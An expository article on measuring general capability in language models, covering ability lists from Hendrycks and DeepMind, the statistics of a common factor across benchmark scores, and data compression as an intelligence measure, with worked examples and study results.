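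These lists have common origins, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent lists would be. Gottfredson cites John Carroll's research in support of g, and Carroll's work is also part of the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted. DeepMind's team also drew on psychology and neuroscience. The lists therefore show that people who study human minds consider reasoning important, but they don't show that language models that are better at reasoning are also better at other things.

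The lists modelled on human abilities all omit data compression, recursive self-improvement, internet use and instruction following. One reason is that psychologists identify abilities from differences in people's test scores. IQ tests don't allow search engines, and nobody can build an improved copy of their own brain, so neither ability produces differences in scores. Instruction following produces little difference because almost everyone who takes such a test can follow the examiner's instructions.

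An AI system may not follow a test's instructions. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' working memory tests, the system must start with the numbers 10, 20 and 30, add 40 to the end and then reverse the list. A system that does not reverse the list fails, however good its memory is.

Hendrycks and colleagues considered self-improvement and internet search. They define "Recursive AI" as AI that can do all AI research and development on its own and so produce markedly more advanced systems, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. They call search a "capability contortion", meaning that it makes up for weaknesses elsewhere, here a model's unreliable recall and lack of lasting memory. They therefore forbid search tools in their test of common sense, but allow them in their one-point test of current affairs.

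DeepMind's team, by contrast, prefers to test a whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and because people will use the whole system. But if a system can look up historical events, a test of its historical knowledge actually measures how well it searches. The team also recognises that a model's apparent intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

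### Six entries of different kinds

Reasoning and planning are kinds of problem solving. A tester can set a logic puzzle or ask for a travel itinerary that meets certain conditions, then check the answer. The remaining four entries are less like mental abilities.

Data compression is both a training objective and a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. However, users rarely want a language model to compress files.

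Users rely on instruction following to use a model's other abilities. A base model may contain the answer to a history question but not output it. Further training can teach it to answer, which will raise its history score even if the training adds no knowledge of history.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which one AI system helps build the next. It takes time, computing power and usually some human work, so a single model cannot display it by answering questions for an afternoon. Researchers can test whether a model has the skills it would need, such as programming and designing experiments, but they have to follow several generations of systems to observe the process itself.

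Internet access is a resource that a developer can provide or remove without changing the model's weights. Using it well is a capability of the model, and includes choosing search terms and judging which pages to trust and when to stop searching.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had a good reason to mix these on one list. They wanted researchers to notice anything that might make AI more capable in general, including changes that don't improve its thinking. For example, if a safety team gives a model a search engine to check its facts, its reasoning stays the same, but it may now correctly answer questions on hundreds of subjects that it used to get wrong. DeepMind's framework would at least include the skill involved as tool use, but a questionnaire based on Gottfredson's statement would not cover it.

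Lists of human abilities can also mix different kinds of entries. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the total score to speed, which depends partly on the computer running the model. DeepMind's team leaves speed out of its ten faculties for that reason but recommends measuring it separately.

A mixed list is hard to use for measurement. A model might solve 70% of a set of logic puzzles, compress English text to one bit per character and have internet access, and there is no sensible way to average these. Each also needs a different experiment. Researchers can train a model on logic puzzles and look for transfer to other tasks, but they would run the same model with and without internet access to learn what that access contributes.

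Mixing kinds can also lead to double counting. A model that reasons better will probably also plan better, choose better search terms and be more useful in AI research, so someone filling in the x-risk sheet could tick four boxes for one improvement. The same problem affects correlations between the entries. If a test of self-improvement consists mostly of difficult reasoning problems, models that do well on it will also do well on reasoning tests, and the correlation will be weak evidence of how either ability relates to a model's other abilities.

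## The common factor behind benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. Researchers summarise this pattern with a common factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. They calculate it with methods psychologists have long used to find g, the general factor in human test results that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Like psychologists, AI researchers have to decide whether a pattern in the scores reflects a real ability.

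### Building a capabilities score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. It gives each of 26 chat models a "capabilities score" based on 12 benchmarks, including school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, medical exam questions and puzzles about everyday situations.

They arranged the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then standardised each column so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. For example, if three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark, their standardised scores are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This prevents a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating the others.

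The next step is principal component analysis. It finds the weights, one per benchmark, that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Larger weights would always produce larger differences, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

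Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. Statisticians call this a projection onto the first component. If all twelve weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29. A model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would then score about 3.5. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, and a very small model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored −7.56. These scores are relative to the other models in the table, so adding several stronger models would lower them all.

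The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models, and for 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models. Such a percentage may look like the discovery of a hidden ability, but it mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate. To see why, suppose that every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, r. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 12. With equal weights, the variance of the weighted total is one twelfth of the sum of all the entries in the 12-by-12 table of correlations. That table contains 12 ones, where each benchmark meets itself, and 132 copies of r. The variance is therefore (12 + 132r)/12 = 1 + 11r, and dividing by the total variance gives the component's share:

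share = (1 + 11r) / 12

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between the benchmarks for chat models. With that average, the formula gives 70.2%, within one percentage point of the published figure. The small difference arises because the real correlations vary and the analysis fits its weights to that variation.

If every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first principal component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, which depends on the number of benchmarks as well as the correlation. When r is 0.5, the share is 62.5% with four benchmarks, 54% with twelve and 51% with forty.

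### Factor analysis and the early studies

Factor analysis is a related method that starts from a model of where scores come from. In the simplest version, a standardised score is the sum of two parts:

score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is an unobserved quantity that differs from model to model. The loading measures how strongly a benchmark depends on the factor, and the remainder covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as a confusing answer format. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis doesn't model these peculiarities separately, so they end up in the components. With one factor and equal correlations of 0.675, factor analysis would attribute 67.5% of the variance to the factor, instead of the 70.2% that principal component analysis attributes to the first component.

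Researchers add more factors if one leaves too much unexplained. In exploratory factor analysis, the calculation determines which benchmarks depend on which factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies this in advance and tests whether the data fit. Researchers often choose the number of factors with parallel analysis, which compares the real results with random data that have no true correlations and keeps only factors larger than chance would produce.

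In one of the first such studies of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The tasks that depended on the language modelling factor mostly measured how well a model predicted text. This factor had a correlation of only 0.22 with reasoning, and the margin of error included zero. One possible reason is that some models had been trained to follow instructions, which was associated with better reasoning scores but worse text prediction.

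The study had almost as many tasks as AI models, and its three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped most of the tasks similarly. Burnell and colleagues' result therefore gives reason to doubt that a single factor is inevitable, but the AI models they tested are now several generations old.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a larger study in 2024. According to Kearns, they began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and reduced these to 591, partly by removing redundant ones. They tried to sort the benchmarks into the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but the data instead fit a general factor that affected every benchmark, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

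*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models built to the same recipe in different sizes. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the next two emphasised mathematics and programming, and the three together accounted for about 97% of the variance. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families scored higher on it than others with the same compute.

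Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict results on tasks outside the original set. They used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, which none of the original benchmarks tested. This is better evidence of a useful indicator than a high percentage of explained variance is, because the prediction could have been wrong.

### Larger and newer samples

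A single factor also appears in more recent results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues see this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure much the same thing provide less information than their number suggests.

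The table compares these studies. The figures for Ilić and Gignac combine the accounts of Kearns and of a later paper by David Krakauer.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% for the general factor |
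| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Standard benchmarks | Principal components | Nearly 80% for the first component |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | Principal components | 71% for the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | 75% for one factor |

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions, rather than overall scores, from more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures for the leaderboard's six benchmarks and preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. They then tested how well each structure distinguished right from wrong answers in data they had held back, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The general factor alone scored 0.90, and adding the benchmark factors raised this to 0.95.

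Ranking models by the general factor gives much the same order as the leaderboard, except at the very top. Hardy and colleagues ranked models this way after adjusting for who submitted them and how they were trained. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 10% stayed there, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A common factor can therefore separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

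The percentages in the table also depend on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to the test. If the general ability has a variance of 9 and each specific skill has a variance of 1, two tests correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. Among more similar models, where the general ability has a variance of only 2.5, the same tests correlate at 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

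According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores, which is less than in most studies of AI models. But those studies include both tiny models and very large ones. A human sample that varied as much would include young children and university students, and its scores would also correlate more strongly than those of adults alone.

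### Did the factor weaken after early 2024?

Krakauer tracks the common factor across successive generations of models. Among the nineteen models in his data with scores on five core benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first component explains 90% of the variance. When he analysed four of the benchmarks separately by release period, the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% among seven from the following six months, and to 64% among four released after that.

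He attributes the decline to changes in how developers build models. In the earlier period, they all improved their models in roughly the same way, with larger networks and more data. Later, some specialised in programming or trained models to work through long chains of reasoning, so abilities no longer rose together.

The evidence for this is thin because the 64% figure rests on only four models, too few for parallel analysis. In every group large enough to test, only one component passed. Krakauer acknowledges these limits but still attributes the earlier decline to real differences between models. That decline was from 92% to 77%, using all five benchmarks and seven models in each period.

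A narrower range of general ability would produce the same decline. In the example above, the tests depend on general ability as much as before, but the models differ less in it, so the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.71. With five tests, that lowers the first component's share from 92% to 77%. This could have happened here, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving less room for the best models to stand out.

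Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks are then negatively correlated, and the average correlation is −0.24. He concludes that there are trade-offs beneath the general factor, such as knowledge improving at the expense of programming.

Most of this result follows from the calculation itself. For each model, the weighted sum of what remains is zero. Because the five weights are almost equal, a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on at least one other. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average pairwise correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlates with programming, which hints at two groups of abilities that a larger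 sample might confirm.

### One scale for models that took different tests

More than half the cells in Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks are empty. Early models were never run on the newer benchmarks, and developers stop reporting results on old ones once every model does well. Ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table, so his main analysis covers only 19 models.

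One way around this is to use the formula from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply to capabilities, in which success depends on the gap between a model's capability and a task's difficulty. Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark, and a newer model gets 88% on it but 50% on a hard one. With the formula's slope set to 1, the newer model is two units more capable than the old one, and the hard benchmark is two units more difficult than the easy one. If a third model gets 88% on the hard benchmark, it is four units more capable than the old model, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

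The research organisation Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models from different years on one scale. The method depends on the benchmarks measuring the same ability. If the easy benchmark tested general knowledge and the hard one tested programming, the four-unit gap would have no clear meaning.

### Many small skills instead of one ability

Psychologists have debated the meaning of Spearman's factor for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation that doesn't require one. In his model, the mind has many small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

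To calculate the correlation between two tasks, suppose there are N skills, each with a variance of 1 across models. Each task uses each skill with probability p, and a model's score on a task is the sum of its strengths in the skills that task uses.

- A task uses about pN skills. They are independent, so the variance of its scores is also about pN.
- Two tasks both use a given skill with probability p × p, so they have about p²N skills in common.
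- Only the common skills make the scores rise and fall together, so the covariance of the two tasks is about p²N.
- A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

correlation = p²N / √(pN × pN) = p

For example, with 1,000 skills and a p of 0.675, each task uses about 675 skills and shares about 456 of them with any other task. The correlation between two tasks is 456/675, or about 0.675, which is the average that Ren and colleagues found. With twelve such tasks, the first component would explain about 70% of the variance, even though the model includes no general ability.

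In Thomson's model, a high correlation between task scores still requires most skills to be useful for most tasks. Suppose a developer trains an AI model on one task and improves some of the skills it uses. Any other task uses about two thirds of those skills, so its score should rise by about two thirds as much. The developer would see substantial transfer, much as if there were a single general ability.

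### Model size as a hidden cause

A correlation can also arise without transfer, when a third thing, such as model size, raises both scores. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems ranging from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. He predicted each task's scores from the models' parameter counts and subtracted the predictions, which lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

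Size therefore explains only part of the pattern. In his results, parameter count accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. If size were the only thing connecting two tasks, their correlation would be the product of each task's correlation with size, which could be no higher than about 0.52. The actual average correlation is well above that.

The common factor also predicted scores on unfamiliar tasks better than size did. Kearns set aside one task at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted a formula to the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using five principal components and 1.16 using five factors from his own statistical model. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both predicted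 the scores far better than size.

But parameter count doesn't capture everything that goes into a model. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of data, and developers have found better training methods over time. To account for this, Krakauer subtracted the improvement expected given each model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. Neither he nor Kearns removed the effects of size, data, training methods and date together, so these may explain more of the correlation than either study suggests.

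Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. His own statistical model replaced it with three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But this model both adds size as a cause and transforms the scores to allow for how they level off near the top and bottom of the scale. When Kearns only transformed the scores, he got almost the same three factors, so the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

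Subtracting the effect of size can also remove part of what the researcher wants to measure, if larger models score higher because they have more general ability. Hardy and colleagues found that size had a strong and consistent effect on the general factor but little further effect on most of the factors for individual benchmarks. One would expect this result whether size improved a general ability or thousands of separate skills, because the general factor would absorb whatever the improvements in separate skills had in common.

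Combining this possibility with Thomson's model shows how misleading a correlation can be. Suppose again that there are 1,000 skills, but each task uses only 100, so two tasks have just ten in common. If the skills were independent, the tasks would correlate at 0.1. Now suppose that larger models are slightly better at everything, which gives any two skills a correlation of 0.02. One skill would then reveal almost nothing about another, but the small correlations add up:

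- The variance of each task is 100 + 9,900 × 0.02 = 298, because its 100 skills form 9,900 ordered pairs.
- The covariance of the two tasks is 10 + 9,990 × 0.02, or about 210. The ten common skills contribute 10, and the other 9,990 pairs contribute the rest.
- The correlation is 210/298, or about 0.70.

Training on one of these tasks would help the other only about a tenth as much, because only a tenth of the improved skills matter to both. Transfer between benchmarks that correlate at around 0.7 could therefore be two thirds or one tenth. Researchers have to train a model on one task and test it on the others to find out which.

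### The choice of benchmarks

A common factor can represent only what its benchmarks test. The 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used consist of text questions, mostly with short answers. If someone added ten more mathematics tests, the first component would shift towards mathematics, even though the models were the same.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on an image version of Raven's matrices were almost unrelated to the common factor. They ran three tests adapted from neuropsychology on up to ten leading models. In one, the models solved a version of Raven's matrices. In another, they searched boxes for hidden tokens and had to avoid reopening boxes needlessly. In the third, they sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. The combined results had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, but when the Raven's puzzles appeared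 as images, the correlation with that average was only 0.09.

A sample of at most ten models is too small to estimate the correlation precisely, and the correlation may have been lower because the models were all strong and so varied little in ability. Still, the result shows that a model's score on the common factor may be a poor predictor of how well it solves a visual puzzle. In Krakauer's data, scores on programming and on a difficult test of general knowledge were also almost uncorrelated, again in a small group of models.

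The factor often does predict results on new kinds of task, as in Ruan and colleagues' forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent. But agent tasks and ordinary benchmarks both rely heavily on written language and programming. Forecasting performance on a task that requires neither would be a harder test of the factor.

### Related models counted as independent

A leaderboard of thousands of models may contain far fewer independent cases. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, blends of existing models, or copies that store their weights less precisely.

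To take an extreme case, suppose a leaderboard has 500 slightly altered copies of a strong model and 500 of a weak one. The benchmarks on which the strong model wins will correlate almost perfectly with each other, because the only large difference in the data is between the two originals. A statistical test that treats the copies as 1,000 separate models will give great confidence in the result, even though there are really only two models to compare and two points always lie on a straight line.

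This is a serious objection to the precise figures from large leaderboards, including those in Kearns's study, but a weaker objection to the existence of a common factor. Ilić and Gignac still found one after removing most of the entries, and Krakauer found one among 19 major releases from a handful of developers. Hardy and colleagues allowed for similarities between models from the same contributor, and their general factor still rose steadily with model size.

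Even models from different developers are not fully independent. Krakauer notes that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers train with the well-known benchmarks in mind. If several companies work on their models' mathematics and programming in the same year, scores in both will rise together, whether or not one ability helps with the other.

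## Data compression

Lossless compression stores a file in fewer bits, from which the original can be recovered exactly. It is closely tied to how developers build language models, because any model that predicts text can also compress it.

### Code length and arithmetic coding

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. Claude Shannon's work of 1948 established the ideal length:

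code length in bits = −log₂(probability)

A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with 1/4 takes 2 bits and one with 1/8 takes 3 bits. A message made of those three symbols takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The probability of the whole message is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and −log₂(1/64) is also 6.

A symbol with a probability of 0.9 should take up only 0.15 bits, but a file can't contain a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding solves this by turning the whole message into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the letters A, B, C and D always have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the message is ABC.

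- The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities. A gets 0 to 0.5, so the encoder keeps that part.
- It divides this part in the same proportions. B gets 0.25 to 0.375.
- It divides again, and C gets 0.34375 to 0.359375, which is 1/64 of the original range.
- It writes the six binary digits 010110, which identify exactly this part of the range.

At each step, the decoder divides the range in the same way and finds which letter's part contains the number. With a language model, the probabilities change after every symbol, but the decoder can get the same probabilities by running the same model on the text it has recovered so far. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the code for an entire message is less than two bits longer than the ideal if the arithmetic is precise enough.

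Log loss, which developers minimise when they train a base model, is therefore the average code length. They usually report it in nats, which use natural logarithms, per token (a word or piece of a word). To convert a loss of 2.0 nats per token, for a model whose tokens average four characters:

2.0 / 0.693 = 2.89 bits per token

2.89 / 4 = 0.72 bits per character

Plain English text normally takes 8 bits per character, so this model could shrink it to about 9% of its size.

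A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a "u" to a text makes the compressed file 1 bit longer and adding a "z" makes it 4 bits longer, the compressor implicitly assigns "u" eight times the probability of "z". Delétang and colleagues used the file compressor gzip in this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs. Gzip did work as a predictor, but its results were incoherent and much noisier than those of a language model.

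### From compression to general ability

Some researchers believe that a good enough compressor would be generally intelligent. Franz (2015), in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, gives a version of the argument that builds on the work of Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter. It has four steps:

1. The best possible compression of some data is the shortest program that outputs the data.
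2. A predictor that favours short programs will learn to predict any data that a computable process generates.
3. An agent that can predict the results of its actions can choose the actions that achieve its goals.
4. Better compression therefore brings a system closer to general intelligence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Legg and Hutter also use this measure to weight environments. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because of the halting problem, since some candidate programs never finish and no general method can identify them. A real compressor can only give an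 upper limit on the complexity.

The predictor in step 2 is Solomonoff induction. It combines the predictions of every program that makes predictions, and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). If S(x) is the probability it assigns to data x, and q is any one of the programs, then:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

Solomonoff induction therefore needs at most ℓ(q) more bits than q to encode the data. If the best program is 10,000 bits long, the overhead across a billion characters is at most 0.00001 bits per character. Across a hundred characters it could be 100 bits per character, so the guarantee is useless for short data. The method also needs unlimited computation, since it runs every program, however slow.

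Step 3 adds a procedure for choosing actions. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its possible actions and picks those with the highest expected reward. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is uncomputable.

The fourth step is the weakest. Even if a perfect compressor would make a perfect agent, a program that shrinks files to 25% of their size may be no closer to general intelligence than one that shrinks them to 30%. Limiting the computation makes the theory computable but not practical. Levin search, for example, tries programs in an order that balances their length against their running time. To find a 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, it may need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second.

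Franz suggests starting with an algorithm that can solve all simple compression problems and measuring partial progress by how complex the problems can become before it fails, but doesn't supply the algorithm.

According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), the idea of using text compression as an intelligence test dates back at least to 1999, when Matthew Mahoney proposed it. In 2006 Hutter set up the Hutter Prize, now worth up to €500,000, for compressing Wikipedia. Entrants currently compress the first billion bytes of a March 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. The rules count the size of the decompression program, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside it. But they know the file in advance and can tailor their programs to it, so a winning entry may not be good at anything else.

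### A text model compresses images and sound

Delétang and colleagues tested whether a model trained mainly on text can compress other data. They converted greyscale photographs and recorded speech into bytes and fed them in pieces of 2,048 bytes to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They compared its compression with that of gzip, PNG, which is designed for images, and FLAC, which is designed for sound. Each dataset was one gigabyte. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size.

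| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Chinchilla, counting its own size | 14,008% | 14,048% | 14,021% |

The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. On either set of figures, Chinchilla beat the specialised formats on data unlike its training text. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns from its input without any change to its weights. One such pattern is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. The small model, with 3.2 million parameters, couldn't adapt in this way, so it more than doubled the size of the images.

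The results are very different when the model's size is included, as in the last row. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and anyone decompressing the file needs a copy. At the rates in the table, one would have to compress nearly 600 gigabytes of similar text before Chinchilla and its output took up less space than gzip's output. The small model takes up a few megabytes, so it still reaches 17.7% on text with its size included.

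Whether to count the model's size depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to compare the abilities of existing models can reasonably ignore it. Solomonoff's theory, however, concerns short descriptions, and a description that needs 140 gigabytes of weights is not short. Delétang and colleagues mention an alternative in which sender and receiver both train the same model from scratch as the data arrive, so only the training program counts, but this would take a great deal of computation for large models.

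The result for sound was also less general than it looked. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) repeated the approach on a wider range of recordings, including music and birdsong, and found that FLAC compressed better than the language model in nearly all cases. FLAC shrank one set of bird recordings about sixfold, compared with fourfold for the language model. One of the two exceptions was a set of short speech recordings. Increasing the model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters barely helped and often made compression worse.

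### Bits per character and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well compression predicts other abilities. They measured how many bits per character 31 base models needed to encode three collections of text: web pages, code and mathematics papers. Each collection contained roughly 100 million characters and was recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They compared these results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

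The correlation between bits per character and models' average scores was about −0.95 within each area and −0.93 overall. It is negative because better compression means fewer bits. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. The relation held across companies and model designs, which makes bits per character a good indicator for base models of that period.

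Compression predicted benchmark scores best when the text matched the benchmark. Compression of mathematics papers predicted mathematics scores better than compression of web pages did, and compression of code predicted general knowledge less well. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than compression of either alone.

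Compression can also help reveal contamination. Alibaba's Qwen models did better on the mathematics benchmarks than their compression predicted, and a separate test suggested that they had seen some of the questions during training. Huang and colleagues excluded the Qwen models when calculating the correlation for mathematics. Collecting new web pages is easier than writing a new benchmark, so testers can replace the text used to measure compression before developers have trained on it.

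Model size and training may again be hidden causes of the correlation, and a change of architecture can improve compression without improving benchmark scores. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared two architectures and found that one consistently needed fewer bits per byte but only matched the other on a programming benchmark.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, dispute that the relationship is linear for programming. When they repeated Huang and colleagues' comparison on newer code models, they found no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmarks were too narrow and that some models scored lower because their answers were badly formatted. One small model, for example, returned 136 empty answers on one benchmark.

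They therefore assembled a wider set of tests, covering several programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code. They also briefly trained each model further on 4,995 examples to teach it the answer format, which reduced the number of empty answers from 136 to one. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself, was then −0.956.

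Suppose that saving 0.1 bits per character raises a model's score from 20% to 30%. If the score follows a straight line, saving another 0.1 bits would raise it to 40%. If the logarithm of the score follows a straight line, the score would rise by half again, to 45%. The typical error was 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the linear one, but these figures are not directly comparable because the first is in logarithms. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of the logarithmic curve. Neither fit can hold indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The choice between them affects forecasts but not which model ranks higher.

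### Writing the short program

A model can predict a sequence well without being able to state the rule behind it. *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires models to state the rule by writing the shortest program that outputs a given sequence of numbers. Some sequences come from real sound, text and human DNA, and others from randomly generated programs that combine simple operations, such as counting upwards and reversing a list.

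About 40% of the programs OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for real data failed to reproduce the sequence, as did 55% of those it wrote for generated sequences. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 78% and 67% of the time. In a sample that Yoran and colleagues checked by hand, more than 95% of the correct programs for real data just repeated the input. The correct programs were on average longer than gzip's compressed version of the sequence.

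Yoran and colleagues also trained models on up to a million generated sequences paired with their programs. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 92.5% of new generated sequences but almost none of the real 128-byte sequences. Training on generated data barely transferred to real data, even though the task was the same.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better programmers. But *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. As sequences became more complex, the models tested found fewer short rules and tended to return the sequence itself. A method that members of the team had developed performed best, and it was also the standard for judging the others in one experiment.

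Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, criticises the SuperARC test for using a fixed set of mostly binary sequences without checking that each has only one reasonable continuation. His test allows rules that depend on general knowledge, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" for the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". He measures difficulty as the number of bits a small language model needs to encode the rule, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses to carry out the rule. A model of human language therefore replaces the arbitrary reference computer that is a problem for universal intelligence.

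Among twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index. These results are promising for a test whose difficulty scale doesn't depend on human or AI success rates, but twelve models is a small sample. A model can also do well on such questions because it knows more geography.

In another experiment, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) compared language models with a small version of Solomonoff induction (*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*). They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language, which let them calculate exactly what a predictor that favours short programs should expect after seeing some examples. They then tested 105 model configurations, and the best answered 92%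 of the questions correctly.

In 45 of the 46 cases where a comparison was possible, the probabilities behind the model's answers were further from the exact ones than those of a baseline that treats every symbol as a random keystroke. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones. This suggests that the models get their answers without approximating this form of Solomonoff induction, which makes the theory a doubtful explanation of their abilities. It doesn't make the models irrational, because they weren't told which programming language the examples came from or how to weight the programs.

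### Limits as an indicator

gzip shows that a system can compress without having other abilities. It replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes. It can shrink Wikipedia to a third of its size, but it can't answer a question about it. LZMA2, the method behind the 7zip program, shrinks the same text to 23%, and is no better at answering questions.

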